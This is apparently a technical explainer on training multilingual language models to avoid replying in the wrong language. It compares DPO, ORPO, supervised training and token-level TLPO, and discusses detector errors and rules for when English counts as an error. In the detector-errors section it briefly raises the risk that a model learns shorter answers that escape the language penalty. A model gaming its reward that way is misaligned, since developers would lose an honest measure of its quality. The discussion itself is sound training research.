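| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
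| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Supervised training nearly matched TLPO when English was exempt, but it lowered accuracy by almost eight points. The drop may be due more to the replies in Bactrian-X than to supervised training itself, since the models imitated text they had not written. Many of those replies probably contain English words, which would explain why the strict pass rate fell below that of the untrained models.

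DPO did better than ORPO here, the reverse of the earlier result with OLMo2, so neither is reliably better. Both lowered accuracy by two to four points. One likely reason is that a rejected Korean reply may contain a single Ukrainian word among hundreds of good Korean ones, and training on the pair makes the good words less probable too.

Under the strict check, DPO also seems to have made the worst replies worse. On the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark, the share of replies that passed rose from 83.5% to 87.9%, but so did the share of wrong words, from 0.35% to 4.1%. If replies were of roughly equal length, wrong words rose from about 2% of the average failing reply to about a third. Fewer replies contained a stray English word, but more were probably in the wrong language for long stretches. Wrong words are therefore worth counting alongside failing replies when training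 on rejected examples.

### How TLPO corrects single tokens

TLPO first has the model write a reply and finds the confusion point, the first token in the wrong language. It then takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most probable at that point and tests each one. Because a single character may take several tokens, the model writes three more tokens after each candidate before the program checks for confusion. Each candidate gets an advantage

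A = p (R − μ) / Z,

where *p* is its probability, R is its reward, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three candidates: two Korean words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a Ukrainian word with 0.3. The Korean words get a reward of 1 and the Ukrainian word 0, so μ is 0.7. The advantages are +0.36, +0.14 and −0.50. Training raises both Korean words in the five-to-two ratio they already had, which helps preserve the model's choice of words. The rest of the reply gets no training signal.

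Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on average when English was exempt, but some losses were larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 2.6 points after training for Arabic, more than with any of the other three methods. Its accuracy on math problems with Arabic instructions dropped from 74.9% to 65.2%. In Korean, its average accuracy rose slightly.

Correcting one token also can't teach a model to prefer a better answer. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that TLPO suits errors with a clear location, whereas a lack of helpfulness is usually spread through a whole reply. A developer would need to combine TLPO with ordinary preference training, where a judge that tolerates replies in the wrong language could still push the model back toward English.

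### Detector errors

Every method that relies on a program inherits the program's mistakes, and short replies are the hardest to classify. The answer "1923" to a Turkish question, for example, is not in any particular language. In Gnani.AI's saved training data, 10.1% of answers to math prompts in Indian languages contained no letters from any script. It is sensible to apply no language term to such replies, but a developer should then check that the model isn't learning to give shorter answers that escape the term.

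fastText seems to confuse Indonesian with Malay, a related language, and a penalty based on that mistake would punish correct Indonesian. Leaving out the penalty when the classifier is unsure, or accepting either label, would reduce the harm but miss some real errors.

Checking the script is more accurate but detects a narrower range of errors. Choo and colleagues inspected 10,937 words that their detector had flagged and found only nine false alarms, mostly caused by unusual emojis. They also put the chance of a missed error at practically zero. That is true of characters from the wrong script, but the check misses a Persian word in an Arabic reply because both languages use the Arabic script. It would be nearly useless for detecting an English reply to a Turkish speaker, since both languages use the Latin alphabet. A reward for using the traditional script would also penalize Hindi replies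 in Latin letters, which a Hindi speaker who types that way may want.

Even a perfect language check doesn't measure whether an answer is good. Raj and colleagues note that an answer in the right script can still be wrong, and a reply that repeats one Hindi sentence ten times would get full marks for language. This is a reason to add the language term to a quality score rather than use it alone. The term is still useful, because a quality score that ignores language doesn't penalize a good answer in the wrong language.

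### When should English count as an error?

Choo and colleagues argue for exempting English because it appears naturally in abbreviations, technical terms and headings, and often makes a text more precise. Their results partly support this. Every preference method reduced accuracy more when training treated English as an error, and the drop with TLPO grew from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

But the exemption has no limit, so a reply written entirely in English passes. Training with this rule therefore doesn't favor Korean replies over English ones when the question is in Korean. The Language Confusion Benchmark's line-level rule is much stricter, since one English line fails the whole reply. The table shows the results of applying four rules to replies to a Korean question.

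| Reply | Every line in Korean | At least 70% Korean | No foreign words except English | No foreign words at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean with a few English technical terms | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Korean with one English paragraph, a fifth of the text | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Korean with one Ukrainian word | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Entirely in English | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

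No single rule gives a sensible result in every row. Requiring each line to be mainly in Korean, and also rejecting words that are neither Korean nor English, would accept the reply with technical terms and reject the other three. This combination would still wrongly reject a Korean reply that quotes a sentence from an English contract, so a training program would need an exception for quotations and code.

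Whether an answer entirely in English deserves the full penalty depends on the reader. A developer could set a smaller λ for English than for other languages, as NVIDIA's annotators deducted less for English than for Japanese in replies to Chinese prompts. A smaller penalty suits a bilingual engineer but not someone who reads only Chinese, and both may type the same question. When nothing in the conversation shows that the user reads English, the full penalty is safer, because users who want English can ask for it.

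For requests like that, the expected language in the training data also has to change, or the program will penalize the model for obeying them. Choo and colleagues avoided the problem by removing every prompt with characters from outside the target language, which cut 4,338 of 67,017 Korean prompts. This filter removes most translation requests, but it also removes ordinary questions that mention an English product name, where a model is especially likely to slip into English.
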